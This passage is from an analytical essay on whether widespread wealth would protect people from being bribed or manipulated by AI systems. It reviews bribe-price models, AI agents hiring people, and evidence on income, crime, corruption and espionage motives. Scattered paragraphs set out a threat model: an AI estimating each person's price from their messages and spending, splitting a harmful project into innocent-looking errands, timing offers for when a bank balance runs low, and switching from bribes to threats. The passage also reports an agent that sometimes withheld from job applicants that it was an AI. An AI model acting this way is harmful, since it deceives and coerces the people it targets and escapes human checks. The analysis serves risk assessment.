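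| Exponent η | Price at £50,000 | Price at £500,000 | Price at £5,000,000 | No sum suffices from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (square root) | £2,530 | £7,940 | £25,000 | never |
| 1 (logarithm) | £2,560 | £25,600 | £256,000 | never |
| 1.5 | £2,600 | £89,500 | £3.9 million | £80 million |
| 2 (−1/w) | £2,630 | £500,000 | none | £1 million |

Nobody knows the exponent precisely, and it probably varies between people. Economists have estimated it from happiness surveys, from how much people choose to work and from the risks they accept. Many estimates lie between 1 and 2, though some lie well outside that range. Any exponent above 1 implies that some level of wealth puts people beyond bribery, but that level depends heavily on the exponent. At 1.25 it is about £2 trillion, which is too high to matter in practice.

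These estimates come from people in present economies, most of them far from material abundance. If Keynes was right that absolute needs can be satisfied, the exponent might rise at high incomes, as people run out of things they want to buy. But a person who has everything she wants for herself may still want money for her children or a cause.

Other people's wealth matters too. Suppose the clerk cares only about how her wealth compares with the average, and her wellbeing is minus the average divided by her wealth. If the average is £50,000 and she alone has £500,000, the last row of the table applies and her price is £500,000. But if everyone has £500,000, her price is only about £26,300. That is ten times her price when everyone has £50,000, so it has risen in proportion to wealth, as in the logarithmic case. Even people who value extra money much less as they get richer might therefore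 stay about as easy to bribe under general abundance, if they want money in order to be ahead of others.

### The briber's budget

A price of £25,600 protects the clerk only if the briber can't easily afford it. Suppose an AI system has £1 million to spend on bribes and everyone it approaches has £50,000. If wellbeing is logarithmic in wealth, the system can bribe about 390 of them. That number stays the same if everyone's wealth and the system's budget both grow tenfold.

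If wellbeing is −1/w, the number of people the system can bribe falls from 380 to 20. Faster growth in the budget makes up for some of this. If the budget grows a hundredfold while people's wealth grows tenfold, the system can bribe 200 people, compared with 3,900 in the logarithmic case. The briber's wealth relative to its targets' therefore often matters more than how well off the targets are. If everyone is comfortable but the owners of AI are thousands of times richer, bribery could be easier than it is now.

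The same arithmetic applies to a briber that needs one gatekeeper. If the system spent its whole £1 million on an official who has £50,000, it could overcome a reluctance of about 60 times D in the logarithmic case and about 19 times D in the other. If both had ten times as much money, the logarithmic figure would stay the same and the other would fall to 1.9. An official for whom extra money loses value faster as she gets richer would then still take a bribe to overlook something minor, but probably not to do something she thought seriously wrong.

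An AI system might also spend its money more efficiently than a human briber. Imagine ten officials whose prices are £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £10,000. A briber who can't tell them apart and offers each £5,000 gets five officials for £25,000. An AI system that could estimate each person's price from their messages and spending would get the same five for £15,000. This saving doesn't depend on how rich the officials are, and it would partly offset any rise in their prices.

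### Paying in things that stay scarce

A clerk who no longer cares much about money may still want a seat on a national commission, a house on a particular hill, or the use of a new AI system months before anyone else. If the briber can supply one of these, it only needs to raise her wellbeing by D, and in the simplest case this requirement doesn't depend on how much money she has.

Money can still buy scarce goods if people can trade them. If there are fifty houses on the hill and everyone becomes ten times richer, the houses will probably cost about ten times as much, so the briber needs ten times the budget, as in the logarithmic case. The houses also give the clerk a reason to keep wanting money, so a society with many such goods would have a lower exponent than one where everything worth having was cheap.

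Nobody can openly buy a seat on the commission, so the briber has to control the appointment or influence whoever does. That is harder than making a payment, but wealth gives the clerk no protection against it. One seat can win over only one official, so this kind of bribe works much better on a single gatekeeper than on an election, where a briber who wants ten thousand votes needs ten thousand such rewards. The later section on status covers how strongly people want these rewards.

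### AI agents that hire people

AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of actions on their own, already offer people money for errands. The best-documented marketplace is RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026 to let agents find, instruct and pay people for physical tasks. Nearly all of these errands are ordinary paid work, not bribery, but they show how easily an AI system can find someone willing to do a small job for little money.

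An AI agent can find applicants very easily. RentAHuman, a site where agents hire people, reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). Its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, now shows a count of more than 787,000 profiles, across over 100 countries. Creating a profile takes little effort, so many of these people may only have been curious, but some clearly wanted the income. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reports that within a week of the launch, people looking for remote work had filled the board meant for agents' tasks. One user in Pakistan advertised that he was available for anything he could do remotely.

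The pay is low. Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 public listings on 20 February and found a median offer of $25 per worker, with three in eight offers below $10. They left out two joke listings of about a million dollars each. Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *Hire a human* that someone in Budapest earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside city hall for ten minutes and recording a video.

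Much less work gets done than the number of profiles suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar found 37 listings marked as completed, but 35 of them showed no places filled. One of the two researchers tried a task that involved following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him. Futurism's *Meat Space* describes a $40 offer to collect a parcel in San Francisco that drew 30 applications and was still open two days later. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers asked for as little as $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Parolari's *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (2026) mentions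 other users who received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid.

It is also unclear how often the employer is an AI. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from 31 May, 404 of which requesters had already cancelled. The site labelled the requester as human for 676 listings and as an agent or bot for 72, which came from only 20 account names. These labels are unreliable. In the February data, 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software, and the site labelled every listing from the two main software channels "human" or close to it. But people can use those channels too, so they don't prove that an AI chose the task. The founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. A Hungarian artist came up with the idea for the Budapest sign. YeckehZaare also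 searched two rival marketplaces and found one listing in total.

A shop in San Francisco gives a clearer case of an AI choosing whom to hire. The start-up Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a store and make a profit, which the store has not yet done. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It didn't always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. Luna hired two full-time workers, and Fortune (2026) reports that another of the company's agents recruited a barista for a café in a similar way. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, so Luna can't pressure them by threatening to withhold it.

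So far, then, AI agents have had far more willing people than money or useful work to give them. The model suggests that this would change with abundance, but not how much. If wellbeing is logarithmic, people who were ten times richer would want about $250 for a $25 errand, and an agent whose budget had also grown tenfold could pay it. Neither study of RentAHuman recorded what the workers earned elsewhere, so the data can't show whether richer people ask for more. (Experiments and lotteries that give people money, which the next section covers, come closer to testing the effect of wealth.)

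Some parts of D have little to do with wealth. In nearly a third of the listings YeckehZaare examined, workers were asked to prove their identity, and a rich person may mind that as much as a poor one. Other parts disappear if the worker doesn't know what the task is for. The listing in Porto gave no reason for the walk, so whoever took it only had to weigh ten minutes of effort against the €9, and had no reason to feel guilty. An AI system could try to split a harmful project into pieces that look just as innocent, which would keep each person's price low even if they would have refused the whole project at any price.

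Not everyone who applies needs the wages. Some applicants for Luna's shop jobs were computer science students curious about working for an AI. Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience, but people like them would probably still apply if nobody had to work for a living.

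## Crime when people receive money

Courts deal with far more thefts and frauds than bribes, so crime offers much more evidence than bribery on whether people who have more money do fewer wrong things to get it. The figures appear to strongly support the security hypothesis. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) reports that American men in the poorest tenth by income are about 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence within five years as those in the richest tenth. In Sweden, which has less inequality and a large welfare state, they are about 20 times as likely. The gap is smaller for convictions of any kind. Among Swedish men aged 30 to 54, 18.7 per cent of the poorest tenth were convicted within five years, compared with 3.5 per cent of the richest tenth.

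These comparisons can't show that poverty causes crime. A conviction can end a career, so crime can also make people poor, and an addiction or a bad start at school can lead to both. To find out how money affects crime, researchers need to study people who became richer or poorer for reasons unrelated to how likely they were to break the law.

### Lottery winners in Sweden and the United States

Cesarini and colleagues used records of 280,783 people in four Swedish lotteries, one of which was a type of savings account that paid out prizes at random. They compared people who had the same chance of winning a given amount, for instance because they held the same number of tickets in the same draw. Most of the prizes were small, but about 2,100 were worth more than $100,000.

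For every $100,000 won, the share of people with a conviction in the next seven years rose by 0.19 percentage points, against an average of 3.77 per cent. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. More importantly, the data rule out a fall of more than 0.11 points, or about 3 per cent of the average rate. Good lawyers might have kept some guilty winners from being convicted, but winning also had no significant effect on whether the police suspected people of a crime.

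The estimate for crimes for economic gain, such as theft, fraud and tax evasion, is less precise. It is a rise of 0.03 percentage points on an average of 0.95 per cent, but the margin of error includes a relative fall of about 13 per cent.

American tax records show who won the lottery but not how many tickets they bought, and people who play for large prizes may differ from people who play for small ones. The researchers therefore compared how often winners of large and small prizes went to prison, among about 1.2 million people who won between 2011 and 2014. They then subtracted the same difference among 0.9 million people who would not win until eight years later. A prize of $100,000 raised the chance of going to prison within seven years by a statistically insignificant 0.04 percentage points, against an average of 1.15 per cent. The data rule out a fall of more than 0.07 percentage points,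 or about 6 per cent of that average.

The researchers found no sign in either country that a prize did more to reduce crime among poor winners or those already in trouble with the law. This held even for the poorest tenth and for the tenth whose background suggested the highest risk of crime. (In Sweden, 62 per cent of that high-risk tenth already had a criminal record.) Estimates for such small groups are rough. The only statistically significant one was an increase in crime among the poorest tenth of Swedish winners, which may be a fluke, since the researchers looked at many groups.

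They also compared these results with the gap between rich and poor by treating each prize as extra income spread over 20 years. If low income caused the whole gap in Sweden, 10 per cent more income should cut the conviction rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The lottery data rule out a fall of more than 0.08 points. In the United States, the gap implies a fall in imprisonment of about 0.1 points, and the data rule out a fall of more than 0.04. Most of the difference in crime between rich and poor adults therefore probably comes from something other than how much money they have now.

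### Two thousand unemployed Finns

*The Impacts of Guaranteed Basic Income on Crime Perpetration and Victimization* (Aaltonen, Kaila and Nix, 2025) studies people much poorer than the average lottery player. In December 2016, Finland's social insurance agency randomly chose 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 on flat-rate benefits. It then paid them €560 a month for two years, whether or not they looked for work or found it. Another 173,222 people stayed on ordinary benefits.

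During those two years, the police suspected 20.5 per cent of the comparison group of a crime, which could be as minor as speeding. The share was 0.5 percentage points higher among those who got the basic income, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results rule out a fall of more than 5 per cent in this share, and of more than about 12 per cent in charges serious enough to reach a district court. Suspected property crime hardly differed between the groups, but because it is rarer, the data are consistent with a fall of up to 19 per cent.

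Many of these people received hardly any extra money, so the result doesn't show that giving poor people money has no effect on crime. The €560 replaced an unemployment benefit that was worth about the same after tax. Recipients who stayed out of work mainly benefited from having less paperwork and no duty to look for a job. Those who found work gained more because they kept the €560 on top of their wages. On average, recipients had about €1,500 (roughly 10 per cent) more to spend per year than the comparison group.

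Aaltonen and colleagues checked whether the size of the gain mattered. They predicted each person's earnings from their background and found that the people least likely to work gained €0 to €1,000 a year, while those most likely to work gained €2,500 to €4,000. The effect on police reports was about the same for both groups. This suggests that small gains don't fully explain the null result, although dividing 2,000 people into several groups makes each estimate imprecise.

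The Finnish trial was a better test of income security than of wealth. Employment offices can normally suspend the benefits of someone who skips a compulsory course, but they could not do this to people in the trial. This made recipients harder for the employment office to pressure, but no less likely to break the law.

### Disabled teenagers who lost their benefits

Deshpande and Mueller-Smith (2022), in *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, found that losing an income had a large effect on crime. Supplemental Security Income is an American benefit for poor people who are disabled or old. Until 1996, children who received it because of a disability nearly always kept it when they grew up. A welfare reform then made officials reassess them at 18 under stricter adult rules, but almost only if they turned 18 after 22 August 1996. Those who turned 18 shortly after that date were much like those who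 did so shortly before, except that they were 36 percentage points more likely to fail a reassessment. Failing cost them nearly $10,000 a year.

The researchers followed both groups for two decades and estimate that losing the benefit raised the number of criminal charges per person by about 20 per cent, from 2.04 to 2.50. This estimate is uncertain, as it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The evidence is much clearer for offences that bring in money (theft, burglary, robbery, fraud, forgery, drug dealing and prostitution), where charges rose by 60 per cent, from 0.63 to 1.0 per person. Other charges rose by about 10 per cent, which could be chance. The likelihood of spending time in prison in a given year rose from 4.7 to 7.6 per cent.

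Some of the young people replaced the money by working. Losing the benefit made the group as a whole 4.4 percentage points more likely to earn at least $15,000 in a year, but 9.3 percentage points more likely to be charged with a money-making offence. Very few combined steady work with repeated offences.

The effect on crime also outlasted most of the difference in income. By 2007 to 2012, many people in the comparison group had lost the benefit too, and the gap between the groups in the share receiving it had shrunk from 45 percentage points to 14. But the gap in money-making offences had grown from 3.6 points to 5.7. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith found that people who turned to crime soon after losing the benefit almost never switched to steady work later. Others worked at first and probably turned to crime when they lost their jobs in the recession. Giving people money at 30 may therefore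 not reverse the effects of losing the benefit at 18.

### Running out of cash

A person with a steady monthly income can still run out of cash before the end of each month. *Does Nothing Stop a Bullet Like a Job?* (Ludwig and Schnepel, 2024) reviews the American evidence on income and crime, including several studies of when payments arrive. C. Fritz Foley compared places that pay everyone's welfare around the same date with places that spread payments over the month. Where everyone was paid at once, property crime rose towards the end of the month, but violent crime did not.

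Jillian Carr and Analisa Packham found that property crime fell when food stamps reached different households on different days. Each household still waited a month between payments, so its own shortage was no shorter. Crime may have fallen because neighbours no longer ran short at the same time and could lend to each other.

A payment can make theft less likely and other offences more likely in the same week. Alaska pays nearly all its residents a yearly dividend, usually $1,000 to $2,000. Brett Watson and colleagues found that property crime fell after the payment, while disorderly conduct rose. Other researchers have found more drug crime and domestic violence around the days benefits arrive.

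Cesarini and colleagues point out that none of this shows what a lasting rise in income would do. But the timing would matter to anyone who wanted to exploit a shortage. An AI system that could see a person's bank balance could hold its offer until a few days before payday, when even someone with an adequate yearly income might have nothing left.

### When a whole community gets the money

*The Impact of an Experimental Guaranteed Income on Crime and Violence* (Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons, 2020) argues that studies of scattered recipients can't reveal effects that spread from person to person, such as someone stealing less because their friends have stopped. It studies Mincome, a Canadian experiment that offered a guaranteed income to everyone in the town of Dauphin, Manitoba, from 1975 to 1977.

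A family of four with no earnings could receive 19,500 a year in 2014 Canadian dollars, about 38 per cent of the median family income. The payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar the family earned. About a fifth of people in the area received a payment at some point, and the rest knew that they could if their income fell. Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons found that rates of total crime, property crime and violent crime all fell significantly in Dauphin relative to other Prairie towns of similar size.

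Advocates of basic income often cite this result. Santens, in *Elon Musk Is Wrong About Universal Basic Income and Crime*, puts the fall at 15 per cent for all crime and 37 per cent for violent crime. He also cites the Namibian village of Otjivero, where reported crime fell by 42 per cent when about 1,000 people received a small monthly grant. Santens says illegal hunting fell by 95 per cent because people had enough to eat.

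A weakness of both projects is that each gave money to only one place. If Dauphin had appointed a better police chief in 1975, it would be hard to separate his effect from that of the payments. The Namibian figures are weaker still because they compare one village with its own past, and a coalition that campaigned for the grant published them. But the villagers were far poorer than anyone in the Finnish trial, so money may have changed their behaviour more.

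The fall in violence in Dauphin is puzzling, because Ludwig and Schnepel conclude that money reduces property crime in the United States but generally does little about violence. They cite an analysis of 20 years of American murders, which classed only 23 per cent as a means to something else, such as cash. It classed the other 77 per cent as acts of anger or frustration, which extra income does little to prevent.

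Money may help more when it lets someone leave a dangerous situation. Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons suspect that Mincome reduced violence between partners, both by easing quarrels over money and by making it possible to leave. Ludwig and Schnepel describe a study of people who called a homelessness hotline in Chicago. Those who happened to call when it had funds were later arrested for violent crime about half as often as those who called when it didn't. Cesarini and colleagues note, however, that their arrests for property crime rose. If being able to leave is why violence fell in Dauphin, the payments worked much like the Brazilian cisterns, by giving people an alternative to relying on someone who had power over them.

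The objection about whole communities is a good one because material abundance would reach everyone, even if these two projects are weak evidence for it. The effects could also go the other way. Ludwig and Schnepel report that property and violent crime rose in US counties enriched by a natural gas boom, although a study in North Dakota found that existing residents committed fewer property and drug crimes. The boom brought in many young men to work, which a general rise in wealth would not do, but it shows that crime can rise in an area even as the area becomes richer and its original residents become more law-abiding.

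### Why the results conflict

Cesarini and colleagues converted several results to a common scale. The table shows these as the change in crime when income rises by 10 per cent. They included two further studies of benefit cuts. Christian Dustmann and colleagues found that property crime rose when Denmark reduced its payments to refugees, and Cody Tuttle found that drug offenders in Florida committed more financially motivated crime after the state barred them from food stamps.

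| Evidence | Change in crime when income rises by 10 per cent |
| --- | --- |
| Gap between rich and poor, Sweden (convictions) | −8.7% |
| Gap between rich and poor, United States (prison) | −8.9% |
| Lottery prizes, Sweden (convictions) | +3.8%, with falls above 2.0% ruled out |
| Lottery prizes, United States (prison) | +2.3%, with falls above 3.8% ruled out |
| Disability benefit (convictions) | −4.7% |
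| Disability benefit (prison) | −13.0% |
| Refugee payments, Denmark | −9.5% |
| Food stamps, Florida | −14.7% |

The conversion is rough because it assumes that lottery winners spend their prizes over 20 years, and that benefit rules affect people only through the money. Cesarini and colleagues doubt the second assumption, and think the conflict may arise because it is wrong. Winners keep their prizes whatever they do, so a lottery prize has a pure income effect. American disability payments stop while a recipient is in prison, and after 12 months there the recipient must reapply. Someone who loses the benefit at 18 is therefore poorer (an income effect) but also has less to lose by going to prison (a substitution effect).

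Deshpande and Mueller-Smith considered this explanation and thought it was secondary. They reasoned that if people were committing more crimes because they now had less to lose by going to prison, violent crime should have risen as well. Charges for violence other than robbery rose by an imprecisely estimated 20 per cent, and the increase came from men who also had charges for money-making offences. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. If most violence comes from anger, attackers are probably not thinking about their benefits, so violence is a poor test of whether incentives matter.

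If Cesarini and colleagues are right, the benefit prevented crime partly because the government could take it away. An income that nobody could take away might then prevent less crime. The inspector, for example, had less to lose if she was caught taking a bribe because her income was guaranteed.

Another possibility is that losing money affects people more than gaining it. Someone who loses a benefit still has to pay rent, whereas someone who wins a prize can leave it in the bank. The evidence for this is mixed. Two studies found that taking welfare or food stamps away from drug offenders increased crime, but two others found no effect from the same kind of ban. Property crime also fell after Alaska paid its dividend, which is a gain.

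Whether people can afford necessities seems to matter more. *Positive Incentives*, by MacLeod and Rivera, adds a similar idea, a "consumption need", to an economic model of crime. Suppose food and rent cost $800 a month. A person with $300 is $500 short, and a gift of $500 removes that reason to steal. The same gift to someone with $2,000 removes no such reason, because they could already pay for both. This fits the findings on young people who lost most of their income and on thefts at the end of the month. It also fits the Finnish result, since the comparison group already had benefits to live on.

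The poorest American lottery winners fit less well, because the prizes had no visible effect on them either. But people with a low yearly income may still have money for food, and some who report little income live with relatives who have more. The data also count only prison sentences, for all offences together, so they could miss a fall in petty theft.

Age may matter too. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith studied people who lost money at 18, when many criminal careers begin, while the typical Swedish lottery player was middle-aged. Cesarini and colleagues also studied winners' children and found that $100,000 of parental winnings did not significantly change the children's risk of conviction in Sweden or of prison in the United States. But the parents controlled that money, so their teenagers could still have been short of cash.

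No study has given a large, permanent income to young people who were both desperate for money and at high risk of crime. The evidence so far suggests that preventing severe shortages reduces theft and similar offences, and that further wealth does little. If so, material abundance would bring most of its benefit at a fairly modest level of income, and countries with good welfare systems may already have much of that benefit. Ludwig and Schnepel caution that very large changes in income could have different effects. They mention that NFL players, who earn an average of about $2.7 million, are arrested less often than the general population for property crime, but not for violent crime. That comparison proves little, since people don't become football players at random, but it fits the same pattern.

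### From stealing to accepting an offer

A burglar usually acts on his own initiative, but a planning clerk targeted for a bribe faces someone who wants her signature in particular and can raise the offer or replace money with something else she wants. A windfall could make her less likely to seek a bribe but still leave her willing to accept a large one.

The closest parallels in the crime data are offences where a customer pays. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith found that losing the disability benefit raised prostitution charges from about 0.01 to 0.05 per person. These rates are low, but the increase is statistically significant. Drug dealing charges rose by about 40 per cent, though this could be due to chance. The prostitution result is fairly direct evidence that a sudden loss of income can make people accept payment for something they would otherwise have refused to do. It is weak evidence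 about how a clerk with a salary would behave, because the clerk has not lost their income.

Most convictions have even less to do with giving in to someone. In the Swedish lottery data, 2.24 per cent of people were convicted of a traffic crime within seven years, compared with 0.95 per cent for crimes of economic gain. Courts learn about thefts mainly because victims complain, but both parties to a bribe have reason to keep quiet, so conviction records might barely change even if wealth made people take fewer bribes.

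The results on violence may carry over better. Someone who wants to start a riot, or provoke an engineer into attacking a colleague, can exploit people's anger, and a higher income seems to give little protection against that. The Finnish trial also offers a little evidence on whether income affects people's risk of becoming victims. About 5 per cent of the comparison group appeared in police reports as victims during the two years, and the basic income made no measurable difference, though the data don't rule out a reduction of nearly a fifth. These reports leave out people who never realised that someone had deceived them.

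The evidence is weakest for gatekeepers. An accountant who embezzles misuses access to something valuable, much as a corrupt official does. But the Swedish study groups embezzlement with theft and robbery, so its results cannot show whether a windfall makes people in such jobs more honest.

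## Corruption, espionage and extremism: motives other than need

A capable influencer has most reason to approach gatekeepers such as the planning clerk, who are seldom poor. Employers mostly give access to valuable things to people with qualifications and a steady work history, and they usually pay them a salary, though volunteers maintain much of the world's free software. A briber can rarely exploit gatekeepers' hunger or unpaid rent, so it has to find something else they want. Studies of officials who took bribes and citizens who gave away their country's secrets give some idea of what that might be.

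### Ghana doubles its police pay

Ghana's government doubled police salaries on 1 July 2010, partly to end bribery at roadside checkpoints. The police had long been Ghana's worst-paid public servants. Customs officers, who stop trucks on the same roads, got no such rise, nor did the police in neighbouring Burkina Faso. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared the Ghanaian police with both groups to estimate how they would have behaved without the extra money.

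The data cover over 2,100 truck trips between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, from 2006 to 2012. At each stop, drivers wrote down the delay, the type of official and the sum they paid. Only drivers whose papers were in order took part, so the police had no obvious excuse for demanding money. The average bribe in Ghana was just under a dollar, but officials there stopped the average truck 16 times.

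After the rise, the police spent 19 per cent longer asking for each bribe, relative to customs officers, and collected 25 to 28 per cent more at each stop. They also let more trucks go without paying (19 per cent, up from 10 per cent), but they stopped each truck more often, so drivers paid about as many bribes as before, and bigger ones.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang explain this with reference points. People judge their income against what they think they should have, and falling short bothers them more than exceeding it by the same amount pleases them. Suppose an officer earns 500 cedis a month and thinks a policeman should have 700, so he needs 200 from drivers. If his salary doubles to 1,000 but he now thinks he should have 1,400, he needs 400. The researchers got this idea from Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra, who told them that the raise had made policemen "more important" and that they now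 needed the income of important people.

The researchers inferred the shift in what officers expected to earn from their behavior, without measuring it directly. Relatives may also have asked the better-paid officers for more help, though Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang doubt that this was the whole reason. The length of a stop is an imperfect measure of police effort, because a driver who had heard about the pay rise might have argued for longer. Police bribes had also been growing relative to customs bribes since about 2008, so the effect of the pay rise on the size of bribes is uncertain. Still, nothing in the data suggests that doubling police pay made officers take less.

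### Places where higher pay helped

In Hong Kong, better-paid officials seem to have been more honest. *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) compared 90 government departments between 1974 and 2019. When a department's average salary rose by 10 per cent, corruption prosecutions of its staff fell by about 2 per cent within one to three years, and convictions fell by 10 to 18 per cent. This relationship broke down around 1997, when Britain returned Hong Kong to China and people were unsure whether the authorities would keep enforcing the law as strictly. It returned once people saw that enforcement was still as strict.

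The risk of losing a good salary should deter officials less when they don't expect to be caught. Ghana raised police pay without increasing enforcement, which may be why its results were so different.

Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani (2026), in *Revisiting the Link between Politicians' Salaries and Corruption*, studied eleven EU countries where local politicians' pay rises when their town's population passes set thresholds. A mayor with 5,010 residents may earn more than one with 4,990, though the two towns are otherwise much alike. The average rise is about 15 per cent. The researchers scored 2.4 million public contracts for corruption risk, using warning signs such as a single bidder or a very short deadline. At thresholds where only pay changed, the score fell by about two thirds, but this estimate comes from just 165 towns. Across all 97 thresholds, many of which also change things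 like the size of the council, it fell by about 5 per cent.

The improvement seems to have come mainly from better candidates becoming mayor. In Italy and Portugal, which limit mayors' terms, higher pay made about as much difference among mayors who could not stand again as among those who could. If mayors had behaved better to keep a well-paid job, the pay should have mattered less to those who were leaving anyway. This evidence is tentative, but it suggests that general abundance may not have the same effect. A post attracts better candidates by paying more than other jobs, and it gains no such advantage when everyone gets richer together.

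In *Plata y Plomo* ("silver and lead"), Pulejo and Querubín (2023) reached a different conclusion about Italian towns with close to 5,000 residents, the point at which the mayor's pay rises by 28.6 per cent, or €558 a month. They found that the same mayors ran cleaner procurement after their pay went up. Towns with better-paid politicians invited more firms to bid and were less likely to price contracts just below the values that trigger stricter checks. Bribes in Italian towns are typically only €2,000 to €3,000, so an extra €558 a month could plausibly make them less tempting.

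This is some of the best support for the security hypothesis among officials, because it suggests money changed how particular people behaved. However, Pulejo and Querubín (2025) add in the published version that the effects faded after three years. The mayors may have got used to the money, as the Ghanaian police perhaps did much sooner.

Higher pay also put officials in danger. *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026), the American Economic Association's summary of the same study, reports that mayors and their cabinets in towns just above the threshold were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer a criminal attack. Criminal groups that could no longer buy favours apparently turned to violence. Someone using an AI system could similarly switch from bribes to threats, and might learn what a clerk fears from the same messages that reveal how much money she wants.

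Comparisons between countries are less encouraging. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, finds that public pay has no significant effect on corruption on average. Higher pay may reduce corruption where public salaries are fairly equal but can encourage it where they are very unequal. This fits the idea that officials care about how their pay compares with other people's.

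All of these studies concern officials whose pay rose relative to what they could have earned elsewhere. In a 1974 model by Becker and George Stigler, the gap between the two determines how large a bribe has to be to tempt an official. An income that didn't depend on work would narrow that gap, as it did for the inspector. Governments could maintain the gap by paying gatekeepers far more than everyone else, or they could rely on penalties other than dismissal.

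### What 209 American spies wanted

People with access to military secrets are gatekeepers, and their betrayals are unusually well documented. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, uses published sources to classify the motives of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. It divides them by when they started into groups of 68, 74 and 67 people.

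Many spies had several motives. The table shows each motive as a share of all motives in its period and, in brackets, the share of people who had it.

| Motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 41% (60%) | 45% (78%) | 28% (55%) |
| Divided loyalties | 17% (25%) | 14% (24%) | 22% (45%) |
| Disgruntlement | 17% (25%) | 17% (30%) | 15% (30%) |
| Ingratiation | 6% (9%) | 9% (16%) | 16% (33%) |
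| Recognition or ego | 2% (3%) | 5% (9%) | 13% (27%) |
| Thrills | 10% (15%) | 8% (14%) | 4% (7%) |
| Coercion | 7% (10%) | 2% (3%) | 2% (3%) |

Money's share of all motives fell from 41 per cent before 1980 and 45 per cent in the 1980s to 28 per cent after 1990, while the shares of ingratiation (the wish to please someone) and recognition grew. Much of the fall in money's share comes from how motives are counted. Herbig found an average of 1.5 motives per person in the earliest period and 2.0 in the latest, and each added motive reduces the others' share of the total. The share of people who wanted money was only slightly lower after 1990 than before 1980, and seems to have been unusually high in the 1980s.

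Herbig also judged which motive was strongest for each person. Money was the strongest for 44 per cent of those who started spying before 1980, 63 per cent in the 1980s and 37 per cent after 1990. Divided loyalties (commitment to another country or a cause) were the strongest for 22, 18 and 35 per cent in the same periods. Recognition was the strongest motive for only one of the 18 people after 1990 who wanted it, and ingratiation for seven of the 22 who had that motive. Flattery and friendship seem mostly to have added to some other reason for spying.

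Herbig had payment data for 50 spies who started after 1990, and 34 of them (68 per cent) received no money, compared with 35 per cent of those who started before 1980. Going unpaid doesn't show that a spy had no interest in money, because across all three periods the authorities intercepted about half of the unpaid spies before they could hand anything over. About a quarter of the unpaid spies acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for money.

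Rising wealth does not explain these trends. Americans were much richer in the 1980s than in the 1950s, yet more of the spies who started in the 1980s wanted money. The definition of espionage also changed. The authorities increasingly pursued people who leaked secrets, broke export controls or acted as agents of foreign governments, and classic espionage fell from 95 per cent of the group in the 1980s to 78 per cent after 1990. People who leak documents to journalists seldom expect payment. In addition, the Soviet Union, the main customer for secrets, collapsed, and more people in sensitive jobs had ties to other countries.

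The numbers are also small. Coercion's fall from 7 to 2 per cent of motives is a difference of five people. Judging motives from press reports and court papers is partly guesswork, and the data include only spies the authorities found. A more reliable finding is that need was never the only motive. Even in the 1980s, about a fifth of the spies had no financial motive that Herbig could identify.

### What the money meant to Aldrich Ames

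Those who did want money did not always need it to live on. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 to get $50,000 for his debts, and went on to make more than a million dollars. Herbig quotes a later interview in which Ames said he did it for the money, though less for what it could buy than "because of what it said about me", which was that "Rick Ames was not a failure".

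If Ames wanted money as proof that he was a success, a guaranteed income might have paid his debts but would not have given him that proof, because money can only prove success if other people have less of it.

Herbig warns that people caught spying tend to see their past motives in a generous light, and Ames may have preferred to sound wounded rather than greedy. But a psychiatrist who interviewed three other spies who had wanted money, Earl Pitts, Robert Hanssen and Brian Regan, also concluded that their underlying motive was a fear of failure. Another researcher found that some convicted spies had needed money urgently and been bad at waiting or planning. If they didn't gamble the money away, abundance would help people like that more than it would have helped Ames.

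### How one recruiter worked

Recruiters often appeal to several motives at once. In 2006, Tai Shen Kuo, a New Orleans businessman secretly working for a Chinese official, met Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, at a party. Bergersen was thinking of retiring from government and hoped to find a well-paid consulting job. Kuo told him that he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan and would need partners.

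Kuo took Bergersen to restaurants and paid for trips to Las Vegas, including Bergersen's gambling there. He first asked for publicly available reports, then restricted ones, and finally classified ones. He said the information was going to Taiwan, which the United States supports, when it was going to China, a deception intelligence officers call a false flag. An FBI camera hidden in a rental car filmed Kuo tucking a bundle of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket. A court sentenced Bergersen to 57 months in prison.

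Herbig lists money as Bergersen's main motive, followed by a wish to please his generous friend and the career boost he expected from the partnership. Material abundance would have made the dinners and perhaps the cash less attractive, but it would have had less effect on the partnership's appeal and would not have affected the lie.

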